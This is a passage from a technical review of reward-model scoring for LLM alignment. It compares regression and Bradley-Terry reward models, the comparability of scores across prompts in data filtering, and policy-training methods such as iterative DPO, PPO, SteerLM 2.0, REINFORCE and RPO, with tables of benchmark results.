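| 1.7B, correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7B, permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
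| 1.7B, omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6B, correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6B, permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
| 0.6B, omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

Using correct means raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.10 to 0.12 points over either control, at both model sizes and in every matched pair of seeds. This was more than the gain from using the larger model, so the 0.6B model with correct means selected better responses than the 1.7B model without them.

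The omitted-mean model has the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, so a developer who chose among the 1.7B models by a RewardBench-style measure would pick the one that selects worst from a pool. All three versions used training settings chosen for the full regression loss, which could have disadvantaged the controls. But the omitted-mean model's accuracy suggests that it trained well and lacked only the information about prompt means.

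### Regression against Bradley-Terry in the same test

A second experiment bears more directly on Wang and colleagues' claim because it includes a Bradley-Terry model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2 and selected from the HelpSteer validation pool. They ran 24 trials each for the regression and Bradley-Terry models to find good training settings.

| Training loss | Top 30%, 1.7B | Top 30%, 0.6B |
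| --- | --- | --- |
| Regression, correct means | 3.222 | 3.195 |
| Regression, permuted means | 3.144 | 3.010 |
| Regression, omitted means | 3.162 | 3.107 |
| Bradley-Terry | 3.042 | 2.989 |

At 1.7B, regression beat Bradley-Terry by 0.18 points in pooled selection. When the same two models were used only to pick the best of four responses to each prompt, the difference was 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero. So regression's advantage is specific to pooled selection, as Wang and colleagues would expect.

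Their explanation accounts for only part of the difference, though. Like the Bradley-Terry loss, the omitted-mean loss is unaffected by prompt offsets, yet the model trained with it beats Bradley-Terry by 0.12 points. Only the remaining 0.06 comes from the prompt means. The 0.12-point difference may arise because the Bradley-Terry loss, unlike squared error, always rewards wider score gaps. This could give some responses such extreme scores that they are selected over better responses to other prompts.

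The exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski lost the weights of the two 1.7B control models after scoring and retrained them. With the retrained controls, the gain from correct means over permuted means rose from 0.078 to 0.103, and the gain over omitted means fell from 0.060 to 0.042.

### Subtracting prompt means from released models

Developers mostly use reward models that others have trained, so the quality of released models' prompt-level scores matters. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on pairs and three, including ArmoRM, trained on ratings. For the rating-trained models they used only the predicted helpfulness, so ArmoRM's gate did not affect its scores.

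Poolwise had two small language models write twelve separate reference responses to each prompt, then subtracted the average score of these twelve from every candidate's score. This centres the scores without changing the order of candidates within each prompt.

| Model | Training labels | Top 30%, original scores | Top 30%, centred scores | Selection replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | 50% |
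| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | 3.06 | 38% |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | 28% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | 31% |
| RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1 | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | 23% |

Centring made the selection worse for all six models. With the newer Skywork model, centring replaced half of the selected responses. The replacements had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for the responses they displaced, so the selection's average rating fell by half the difference, 0.33 points.

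Two of the three pair-trained models lost more from centring than any rating-trained model did. If their offsets were arbitrary, centring should have helped them, as it helped model B in the example. The Bradley-Terry loss permits arbitrary offsets, but training on pairs evidently didn't produce them here. A higher score from one of these models is therefore evidence of a better response, even when the responses are to different prompts.

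The rating-trained models select slightly better responses, averaging 3.31 compared with 3.24 for the pair-trained ones. This is weak evidence for training on ratings, because ArmoRM and the Mistral model were trained on HelpSteer ratings and so had already learned from the same annotators. The matched training runs are a fairer comparison.

Centring also led to worse selections on datasets other than HelpSteer. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the share of selected responses that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models. On news summaries, the selected summaries covered less of the reference content for five of the six models, though one of those five drops was within the margin of error. Centring also led to worse selections on HelpSteer when Modrzejewski and Radzikowski prompted Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku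 5.5 to rate the responses.

A prompt's average score reflects the prompt's difficulty as well as any arbitrary offset, and centring removes both. The results show that the useful information about difficulty outweighs the offset, but the offset could still be substantial. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore tried subtracting only a fraction of the prompt mean, choosing the fraction on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half. The best fraction was almost always zero. More flexible corrections fitted to human ratings brought no clear improvement either.

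### Why models trained on pairs share a scale

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found further evidence that the prompt-level scores of pair-trained models are systematic. They tried to predict, from a prompt alone, the average score that a language model's responses to it would get. For each of 4,000 prompts, they sampled 32 responses from each of five language models and averaged the scores. They then fitted a linear model to an embedding of the prompt, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, and tested it on prompts it had not been fitted to.

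The predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variance in average scores from a small OpenAssistant reward model. Part of this reflects broad differences between coding, mathematics, instruction following and general chat, but the predictions still explained 19 to 50 percent of the variance within each category. Two other Bradley-Terry models gave broadly similar results, apart from some low values for mathematics and instruction following. Such predictions would fail if training had given each prompt an unrelated offset.

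Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest two reasons and call both speculative. Preference datasets usually contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may generalise best by learning one scale for all prompts. And some responses, such as refusals, may lose their comparisons on nearly every prompt, giving the network common reference points.

A predictable prompt-level score can still be wrong. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 models they tested gave lower average scores on the longer half, by up to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings hardly differed between the halves, and for ten of the models the drop was clearly larger than the drop in human ratings. Filtering by these scores would discard more answers to long prompts than the human ratings justify.

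Hasanaliyev and colleagues use their predictions for routing, or deciding which of several language models should answer a prompt. This works well, but it doesn't test whether scores can be compared across prompts. A router compares the expected scores of different language models on the same prompt, so any offset specific to that prompt cancels.

### How much of the variation lies between prompts

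Another way to look for misplaced offsets is to ask how much of the variation in scores lies between prompts. If $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_W^2$ the variance among responses to the same prompt, the between-prompt share is

$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2}.$$

The share is 0 when responses to the same prompt are no more alike in score than responses to different prompts, and 1 when all responses to a prompt get the same score.

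On HelpSteer2's validation set, the share was 34 to 64 percent for the six models and about zero for human helpfulness ratings. On HelpSteer, it was 45 to 65 percent for the eighteen released models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested and 26 percent for human ratings. The models' scores therefore depend much more on the prompt than human ratings do.

Some of this difference comes from the human ratings. The noise in HelpSteer's single ratings adds to the variation within each prompt. Without that noise, the human share might be roughly 32 to 55 percent, depending on how noisy the ratings are. In HelpSteer2, annotators rated the two responses in sequence, which may have led them to exaggerate the contrast. The responses also often came from models of very different sizes. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't separate these explanations.

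A regression model can still learn something from prompt means in HelpSteer2, even though the human share is near zero. That near-zero share means only that one response's rating doesn't help to predict the other's. The mean of the two ratings still shows whether the pair was good or bad, which the comparison label leaves out. For example, two responses rated 4 and 3 produce the same preference as two rated 1 and 0.

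The size of the share is a poor measure of how well a model selects responses, because stretching the top of the scale for all prompts can change the share without changing which responses are kept. A more informative test is whether a model gives higher scores on the prompts where people give higher ratings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the model's average score on half of a prompt's HelpSteer responses with the average human rating of the other half. The correlation across prompts was 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the first half correlated more strongly with those of the other half, at 0.38, even though they were the average of only two ratings.

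Differences between prompts account for 81 percent of the variation in ArmoRM's final score on HelpSteer2, compared with 51 percent for its predicted helpfulness. On HelpSteer, the figures are 65 and 49 percent. This is consistent with the gate, which sets the weights from the prompt alone, adding a different offset for each prompt. ArmoRM's result in the selection test used only predicted helpfulness, so it isn't evidence that the final score is suitable for filtering.

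### WildReward and labels from users

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) derived absolute labels from users' replies instead of paid annotators' ratings. They took conversations from WildChat, a large collection of chats between people and chatbots, and had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b judge from each user's next message how satisfied the user was with the response. Dropping neutral cases left about 186,000 responses, labeled from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction).

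The model learns the probabilities that the label $y$ is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and its score is the expected label:

$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3).$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 2.8. Peng and colleagues chose this method, called ordinal regression, because it doesn't assume that the steps between levels are equally large. That is true of the training loss, but the final score reintroduces the assumption by counting each step as 1.

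WildReward's scores were tested for comparability across prompts on 948 responses from conversations held back from training, by measuring how often a response that satisfied its user scored higher than one that didn't. WildReward clearly beat several conventional reward models. However, the test labels came from the same source as its training labels and were produced by nearly the same procedure, so WildReward had been trained on this exact task and the others hadn't. In Poolwise, WildReward's selection from HelpSteer had an average rating of 3.24, towards the lower end of the range for the six models in the table. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to extend to ratings by annotators.

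Peng and colleagues also report that WildReward is well calibrated when comparing two responses to the same prompt. They converted the gap between the two scores into a confidence that the higher-scoring response is better. On average, this confidence differed from the actual accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for ArmoRM. Because prompt offsets can't affect this result, it doesn't show whether scores can be compared across prompts.

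User labels can also be biased against correct refusals, because people complain when a chatbot refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 labels that reflected such complaints. Their 4B model preferred the refusal in 90.4 percent of the relevant RM-Bench pairs with this correction, but in only 28.5 percent without it. A few hundred bad labels for one type of prompt can therefore be enough to distort an absolute scale and make its scores less comparable across prompts.

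### Filtering training data with a fixed threshold

*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives fixed score thresholds as the reason for filtering with regression models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested how well such thresholds carry over to new data. For each model, they found the threshold that kept 30 percent of responses to one half of the HelpSteer validation prompts. Those thresholds kept 26 to 35 percent of responses to the other half. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six models.

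Training on ratings didn't make the thresholds more stable. Only the older Skywork model, which learned from pairs, had a stable threshold, keeping 32 to 33 percent of responses. All three rating-trained models kept more than half of the HelpSteer2 responses, and all three pair-trained models kept less than half.

A dataset with more good responses should have more of them above the threshold, so keeping more responses from HelpSteer2 isn't necessarily a mistake. Its ratings have nearly the same average as HelpSteer's but are more spread out, so more of them are probably at the top of the scale. The responses kept from HelpSteer2 had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.39, about the same as those kept from the HelpSteer prompts used to set the thresholds. But 3 to 9 percent of them had ratings below 2, compared with at most about 3 percent for those HelpSteer prompts.

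A developer who needs a certain amount of data should therefore rank the new pool and keep the top fraction, instead of reusing a score threshold from another dataset. One who needs a minimum quality should have people rate responses near the proposed threshold, with enough from each type of prompt to check whether the model scores any type too generously. These ratings can also help choose the reward model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose among nine models by the quality of the responses each selected instead of by within-prompt accuracy, the average rating on new prompts rose by 0.04 points. The gain disappeared without the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating, which within-prompt accuracy ignores.

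A higher average rating also doesn't guarantee better training data. The easiest way to raise it is to keep responses to easy prompts, where most responses are good. In the HelpSteer pool, selecting 454 responses by their original scores kept 29 to 102 more from the best-answered third of prompts than selecting by centred scores did. A decent answer to a hard prompt may teach a language model more than an excellent answer to an easy one, and Poolwise doesn't measure that.

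Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a preliminary test of the effect on training. They filtered one pool by original scores and by centred scores, keeping 30 percent each time, and used DPO to train a 1.7B language model on each selection. The selections overlapped by less than half, but neither of two judge models preferred one trained model over the other. Both trained models won only 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the model they started from. Since the training had no visible effect, the test could hardly have detected a difference between the filters. It remains unknown whether better pooled selection leads to a better policy.

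## HelpSteer2: one regression reward model in three alignment methods

The filtering experiment in Poolwise left open whether better scores lead to a better policy. Two years earlier, in *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues had trained policies with three alignment methods, using scores from their Llama 3 70B regression reward model, which predicts five ratings. Iterative DPO converts the scores into preference pairs, PPO uses the score itself as the reward, and SteerLM 2.0 trains the policy to produce responses that match a specified set of ratings.

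All three methods build on Daring Anteater, a set of 100,000 conversations. An earlier Nemotron-4 340B model and Mixtral generated about 93 percent of them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of Llama 3 70B on these conversations produced the SFT model, the starting policy for DPO and PPO.

### Iterative DPO: best against worst

For the first round of DPO, Wang and colleagues used the human ratings in HelpSteer2 instead of the reward model. They made each prompt's two responses into a pair, with the more helpful one preferred, and dropped prompts whose responses had equal helpfulness ratings. This removed almost 30 percent of the training prompts and left 7,221 pairs.

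The reward model was first used in the second round of DPO. The policy from the first round wrote ten responses to each of 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts, and the reward model gave each response a goodness score, the weighted sum of predicted helpfulness, correctness and coherence. For each prompt, the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair.

Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of ten responses gives a clear preference pair when the responses really differ in quality. When they don't, the reward model's errors determine which responses are paired. If ten responses are equally good and the scoring errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest and lowest scores will still differ by about 0.9 on average. DPO treats this pair like one with a real gap of 5 points.

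### PPO: one mean for all prompts

For PPO, the policy wrote responses to the HelpSteer2 prompts. Wang and colleagues standardised each goodness score $g$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of the HelpSteer2 responses:

$$r = \frac{g - \mu}{s}.$$

The average human ratings imply a $\mu$ of about 5.9. If coherence correlates with correctness about as strongly as with helpfulness, $s$ is about 2. A response with a goodness score of 7 then gets a reward of 0.55, and one with a score of 4 gets −0.95.

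The KL penalty had a weight of 0.003, which hardly restrains the policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective makes the higher-reward one $e^{333}$ times as likely. The short training run did more to keep the policy close to the SFT model, since it lasted at most 64 updates with 128 responses each, about 8,200 responses in total.

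### SteerLM: writing the rating into the prompt

Yi Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced SteerLM in 2023 as an alternative to reinforcement learning. First, a model that predicts ratings annotates an existing set of conversations. The policy then learns to reproduce these conversations with the ratings written into the prompt, so a poor response serves as an example of a helpfulness rating of 1. When using the policy, the developer writes the desired ratings into the prompt.

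For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues annotated Daring Anteater with the 70B reward model. At test time, they asked for scores of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 on complexity and verbosity. In the original HelpSteer work, they had asked for 4 on all five. They lowered the complexity and verbosity scores because HelpSteer2 responses are about three times as long as HelpSteer's, and the lower settings gave better results.

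Researchers still use the method as a baseline for steering language models. *Steerable by Design* (2026) fine-tunes a 2.8-billion-parameter model on prompts that begin with such a list of attributes and levels.

However, SteerLM trains the policy to imitate the annotated responses without checking whether a new response written for "helpfulness 4" would actually get a 4. It also has no penalty to keep the policy near its starting point. When *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) tested a version of SteerLM on dialogue, the policy drifted far from the SFT model and reached a very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigned its text low probability. The policy trained with DPO stayed close to the SFT model. That version of SteerLM used different feedback and training data from NVIDIA's, so the result may not carry over.

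### SteerLM 2.0: from a score to a target distribution

SteerLM 2.0 uses the reward model to define a target distribution of responses for a requested rating, then trains the policy towards that distribution.

A regression model returns a single number, but the method needs a probability for every rating. Wang and colleagues divide the score by 4 to get $r$, which lies between 0 and 1, then use a Beta distribution with parameters $24r$ and $24(1-r)$. They chose 24 because it matches the spread in the training data. A score of 3.2 gives $r = 0.8$ and parameters of 19.2 and 4.8. This distribution has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.08, or 0.32 points on the rating scale.

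Each rating gets the probability that falls within its interval. If the boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring ratings, a score of 3.2 means a 79 percent probability of a 3, 18 percent of a 4 and 3 percent of a 2.

Next comes Bayes' rule. Write $a$ for the requested ratings and $P(y|x)$ for the probability of the response under the SFT model. The ideal policy is

$$P(y|a,x) = \frac{1}{Z(a,x)}\,P(y|x)\,P(a|x,y),$$

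where $Z(a,x)$, a sum over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to one. A response is likely under this policy if the SFT model might plausibly write it and the reward model would probably give it the requested ratings. The formula has the same form as the solution of the KL-regularised objective, with $\log P(a|x,y)$ as the reward, the SFT model as the reference policy and $\beta = 1$. SteerLM 2.0 therefore has the anchor that SteerLM lacks.

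The policy $Q_\theta(y|a,x)$ should come as close as possible to this ideal, as measured by the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q_\theta$. If one could sample from $P$, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the samples would do. Since the sum over all responses is out of reach, Wang and colleagues sample ten responses from the original SteerLM model, $Q'$, and correct for the difference with weights:

$$w_i = \frac{P(a|x,y_i)\,P(y_i|x)}{Q'(y_i|a,x)}, \qquad w_i' = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

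These weights are never negative, so training on them alone would push up the probability of every sample, good or bad. *BRAIn* (2024), which supplied the remedy, identifies this as a problem when the samples come from a model far from the target. The remedy is to subtract a baseline based on the policy's own current probabilities:

$$b_i = \frac{Q_\theta(y_i|a,x)}{Q'(y_i|a,x)}, \qquad b_i' = \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}, \qquad \nabla_\theta L \approx -\sum_i (w_i' - b_i')\,\nabla_\theta \log Q_\theta(y_i|a,x).$$

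The table shows the calculation for three responses when the only target is a helpfulness score of 4. To keep the example simple, the SFT model and the original SteerLM model give each response the same probability. Training starts with $Q_\theta = Q'$, so each baseline is one third.

| Predicted helpfulness | Probability of a 4 | Weight $w'$ | Baseline $b'$ | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
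| 3.8 | 0.933 | 0.828 | 0.333 | +0.495 |
| 3.2 | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.333 | −0.174 |
| 2.8 | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.333 | −0.320 |

Training raises the probability of the first response and lowers the probabilities of the other two. These changes stop when the policy's relative probabilities match the weights. The middle response then still has 16 percent of the three responses' combined probability. DPO, like the Bradley-Terry loss, has no such stopping point for a single pair.

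An NVIDIA guide lists three log-probabilities to store for each sampled response, one for each factor in $w_i$. Only $Q_\theta$ has to be recomputed during training. Wang and colleagues ran two iterations on 20,000 Daring Anteater prompts and sampled from the improved policy for the second.

### Results on four benchmarks

Wang and colleagues evaluated the policies on four benchmarks:

- MT Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 Turbo grades the answers from 1 to 10.
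- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The score is the share of probability that the policy gives to the true answers among the options.
- AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 mostly simple instructions. GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with its own answer to the same instruction, and the win rate includes a correction for length.
- Arena Hard has 500 difficult requests, more than half of them about code. GPT-4 Turbo compares the answers with those of an older GPT-4.

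| Model | MT Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4-0613 | 8.12 | 0.5900 | 30.20 | 37.9 | 1,057 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8.16 | 0.6181 | 34.40 | 41.1 | 1,683 |
| SFT model | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.87 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| DPO on human ratings | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.70 | 41.8 | 1,532 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.17 | 42.5 | 1,492 |
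| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.17 | 39.9 | 1,497 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.5919 | 31.10 | 39.3 | 1,444 |
| SteerLM 2.0, iteration 1 | 8.24 | 0.5911 | 31.10 | 38.8 | 1,523 |
| SteerLM 2.0, iteration 2 | 8.28 | 0.5913 | 29.93 | 39.1 | 1,472 |
| SFT on Open Assistant | 6.75 | 0.5137 | 13.94 | 9.8 | 676 |
| SteerLM on Open Assistant | 7.44 | 0.5713 | 20.87 | 19.2 | 1,001 |

On each of the four benchmarks, at least one of the new policies beats Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct or matches it within the standard error, but no single policy does so on all four. Most of the quality comes from the supervised stage, where replacing Open Assistant with Daring Anteater raises MT Bench by 1.21 points. The best alignment method adds 0.32. The Arena Hard scores have 95 percent intervals of roughly ±2.3 points, so even the gain from iterative DPO could be due to chance.

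The methods differ most clearly on TruthfulQA, where iterative DPO raises the score from 0.6025 to 0.6328 and PPO lowers it to 0.5629. Wang and colleagues attribute the rise to the human ratings. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2, so the more helpful response in a pair is usually also the more accurate one. The first round of DPO achieved nearly all of the gain, which is consistent with this explanation and means that the reward model contributed almost nothing to the gain.

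HelpSteer2 suggests that the policy may have lost accuracy under PPO because the dataset's prompts include few multiple-choice questions. But accuracy rose in the first round of DPO, which used prompts from the same dataset. The way PPO trains, or the reward it used, is a more likely cause. Running PPO on the Daring Anteater prompts, and DPO on pairs sampled from the policy for the HelpSteer2 prompts, would help to separate these explanations.

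The HelpSteer2 paper attributes SteerLM's lead on MT Bench to SteerLM 2.0's comparison of ten similar responses, which teaches the model to avoid small mistakes on prompts with many requirements. But the original SteerLM, which makes no such comparison, had already scored 8.17, so the comparison can account for only the 0.11 points that SteerLM 2.0 added.

### Why the results don't rank the methods

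The three methods share a reward model but differ in almost everything else.

| | Iterative DPO | PPO | SteerLM 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | SFT model after DPO on human ratings | SFT model | SteerLM model |
| Prompts | Daring Anteater | HelpSteer2 | Daring Anteater |
| Sampled responses | 200,000 | About 8,200 | 400,000 |
| Predicted ratings used | Three | Three | Five |
| Compute (node-hours) | 656 | 32 | 1,184 |

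Iterative DPO starts from a policy already trained directly on human labels. PPO used only a small fraction as many responses as the other two methods. SteerLM 2.0 has a target for verbosity, which the goodness score ignores. The compute figures exaggerate how much the methods' compute needs differ, because inefficient text generation took up much of the time for iterative DPO and SteerLM 2.0.

Wang and colleagues also used MT Bench, the benchmark on which SteerLM 2.0 does best, to choose which checkpoint of each run to keep. This favours methods with more checkpoints or noisier scores. A fair comparison would use the same starting policy, prompts and number of sampled responses for every method, and would choose checkpoints on a separate set of questions.

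### Do prompt offsets make alignment harder?

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues argue that Bradley-Terry models make alignment difficult because their scores include an offset that varies by prompt and does not affect the training loss. This offset cancels in the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective, so any harm must come from how a method approximates that solution or from using a different objective.

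Adding the same offset to all ten scores does not affect iterative DPO, because the best and worst responses stay the same. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves that pairwise losses in general are unaffected by such shifts.

*Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding a term that depends only on the prompt to the reward changes PPO's policy gradient but not DPO's. Wang and colleagues subtracted the same mean from the rewards for all prompts, which leaves each prompt's offset in the reward. PPO's value network can learn to predict and remove these offsets, but only from the same few thousand responses that the policy learns from.

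A regression model doesn't solve this problem, because accurate scores also differ between prompts, and a real difference in difficulty adds the same noise as an arbitrary offset. Suppose the policy's two responses to an easy prompt have goodness scores of 7.0 and 6.4, and its two responses to a hard prompt have scores of 5.0 and 4.0. Subtracting a mean of 5.9 and dividing by a standard deviation of 2 gives rewards of 0.55 and 0.25 for the easy prompt and −0.45 and −0.95 for the hard one. Until the value network learns to predict the difference between the prompts, PPO reinforces the worse answer to the easy prompt and discourages the better answer to the hard one.

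Subtracting a separate baseline for each prompt, such as the group mean in GRPO, removes offsets from both regression and Bradley-Terry scores. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) proves that this also holds for groups of partial solutions to coding tasks.

The argument holds best for SteerLM 2.0, because the probability of a 4 depends on the level of the score. In the example above, the responses with scores of 3.2 and 2.8 have probabilities of 0.179 and 0.015, a ratio of about 12 to 1. Adding 0.6 to both scores raises the probabilities to 0.933 and 0.413, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1, so the offset changes the ideal policy. A Bradley-Terry model whose scores range from −33 to 3 couldn't be used here without first mapping those scores to ratings.

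Wang and colleagues didn't train any policy with a Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2*, so they had no experimental evidence for their claim. Their next paper provides some, though it wasn't designed to test offsets.

### Later trials with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already aligned. They mainly used their hybrid reward model, trained first on ratings and then on comparisons, but also ran PPO with the older 70B regression model from *HelpSteer2*.

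| Policy | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard | Mean length (characters) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO, pairs from ratings | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 | 1,609 |
| DPO, collected preferences | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| Margin DPO, collected preferences | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| Scaled DPO, collected preferences | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
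| PPO, regression model | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO, hybrid model | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, hybrid model | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The two plain DPO runs are the most direct test of how well preference pairs converted from ratings work for training a policy. Both runs use the same dataset and the same search over settings, but one trains on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings and the other on the preferences that annotators stated. The run with stated preferences scores 5.1 points higher on Arena Hard and 7.8 points higher on AlpacaEval, which is more than the reported errors would explain. The two runs score nearly the same on MT Bench.

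Some of that lead may come from filtering. NVIDIA removed collected preference pairs when annotators disagreed about the winner, whereas the winner of a pair derived from ratings can be decided by a small difference between two noisy averages. Applying the same agreement filter to both sets would show how much the comparisons themselves contribute. The margin and scaled versions of DPO, which use the strength of each preference, made no clear difference on Arena Hard.

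All four DPO runs also ended below the starting policy on Arena Hard, although in June training on the rating-derived pairs had raised the weaker SFT model's score from 39.6 to 41.8. Older NVIDIA models and Mixtral wrote most of the responses in these pairs. If a policy already writes better answers than both responses in a pair, learning to prefer one over the other may help little or even do harm.

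With PPO, the older regression model lowered Arena Hard from 55.7 to 49.3, while the hybrid raised it to 58.6. The two runs differ in too many ways to show that regression rewards damage a policy. The hybrid was built on a newer base model and scored 94.1 on RewardBench, against 88.8 for the regression model. It also benefited from two rounds of PPO, which didn't help with the regression model. Response length changed in opposite directions, and the Arena Hard scores aren't corrected for length. A closer comparison would be PPO with the helpfulness-only regression model from the same paper, which has the newer base model and scores 93.0 on RewardBench, but that run is missing.

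REINFORCE raised the Arena Hard score to 85.0, above the 79.3 listed for GPT-4o at the time. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, and the baseline for each response was the average score of the other three. With scores of −2, −4, −5 and −9, the first response has a baseline of −6 and an advantage of 4. Adding 10 to all four scores leaves the advantage at 4, so an offset shared by all responses to a prompt has no effect. The most successful policy in either paper was trained with a reward model whose final stage leaves these offsets undetermined. This suggests that they are not a major obstacle when baselines are computed separately for each prompt.

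Wang and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's advantage over PPO to this baseline, because PPO's learned value network can be biased and unstable. But REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses per update, and the two runs had different learning rates and KL penalties. No run combined REINFORCE with a regression model, so we can't tell from the 85.0 which kind of reward model is better for training a policy.

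The responses also became 27 percent longer. Length can't explain all of the improvement, since the AlpacaEval score is corrected for length and still rose by 19.5 points. Some of the extra text is useful. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the REINFORCE policy listed the letters one by one and counted three, while the starting policy and the DPO and PPO versions answered two.

Scores on tests with checkable answers changed much less. The policy went from 80.5 to 83.5 on the coding benchmark HumanEval, from 91.6 to 90.9 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and from 82.2 to 82.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Most Arena Hard requests involve code, yet the policy gained 29 points there and only 3 on HumanEval. This suggests that much of the Arena Hard gain comes from how the policy explains and presents its answers, or from a style that GPT-4 Turbo tends to rate highly.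 Human ratings of both policies' answers, with length held roughly equal, would help to distinguish these explanations.

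## Nemotron-4 340B: training the policy to match score gaps

NVIDIA used Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO) to align Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, the chat model it released alongside Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Like iterative DPO in *HelpSteer2*, RPO trains on pairs of responses, but it uses the difference between their reward model scores to set a target for each pair. Iterative DPO used the reward model only to pick the best and worst of ten responses, and ignored how far apart their scores were.

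### Two pairs with the same label

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to one prompt at 3.6 and 3.4, and two responses to another prompt at 3.6 and 0.8. A second rater might well reverse the order of the first pair, while the second pair contains one clearly bad response. Converting the scores to preferences gives both pairs the same label, so DPO treats them alike. Its loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta_\pi)$, where the policy's implied gap $\Delta_\pi$ is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected one. When training starts from the reference policy, the gap is initially 0. DPO pushes the gap up with a strength of $1-\sigma(\Delta_\pi)$, the magnitude of the loss's slope, which starts at 0.5. The push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero, even if the rejected response is almost as good as the preferred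 one.

A larger β doesn't solve this. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy that can set each response's probability freely and a dataset in which each response appears in only one pair. The loss then approaches its minimum only as the implied gap goes to infinity, and β affects only how fast this happens. A policy can reach the same minimum while giving preferred responses almost no probability, as long as it gives rejected responses none. The rest of the probability can go to text that appears nowhere in the data.

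A model that ignores word order shows how this can happen. Suppose the preferred response is "the film was good" and the rejected one is "the film was bad", so they differ only in the last word. DPO raises the probability of "good" and lowers that of "bad", and the model ends up giving "good good good good" a higher probability than the preferred response.

During DPO, NVIDIA saw the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fall while the gap between them grew, even when the preferred responses were good. Gains on one benchmark also tended to come with losses on another. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO substantially lowered the probability of rejected responses that GPT-4 had rated 5 or higher out of 10.

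### A target for each pair

Write $\Delta_r = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ for the reward model's gap. RPO turns this gap and the policy's implied gap into preference probabilities, $p = \sigma(\eta\Delta_r)$ and $q = \sigma(\Delta_\pi)$, and minimises the KL divergence between them:

$$L_{\text{RPO}} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The multiplier $\eta$ converts points of reward into units of implied gap. NVIDIA set it to 1, so the pair with scores of 3.6 and 3.4 has a target gap of 0.2, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.55. The pair with scores of 3.6 and 0.8 has a target gap of 2.8 and a probability of 0.94.

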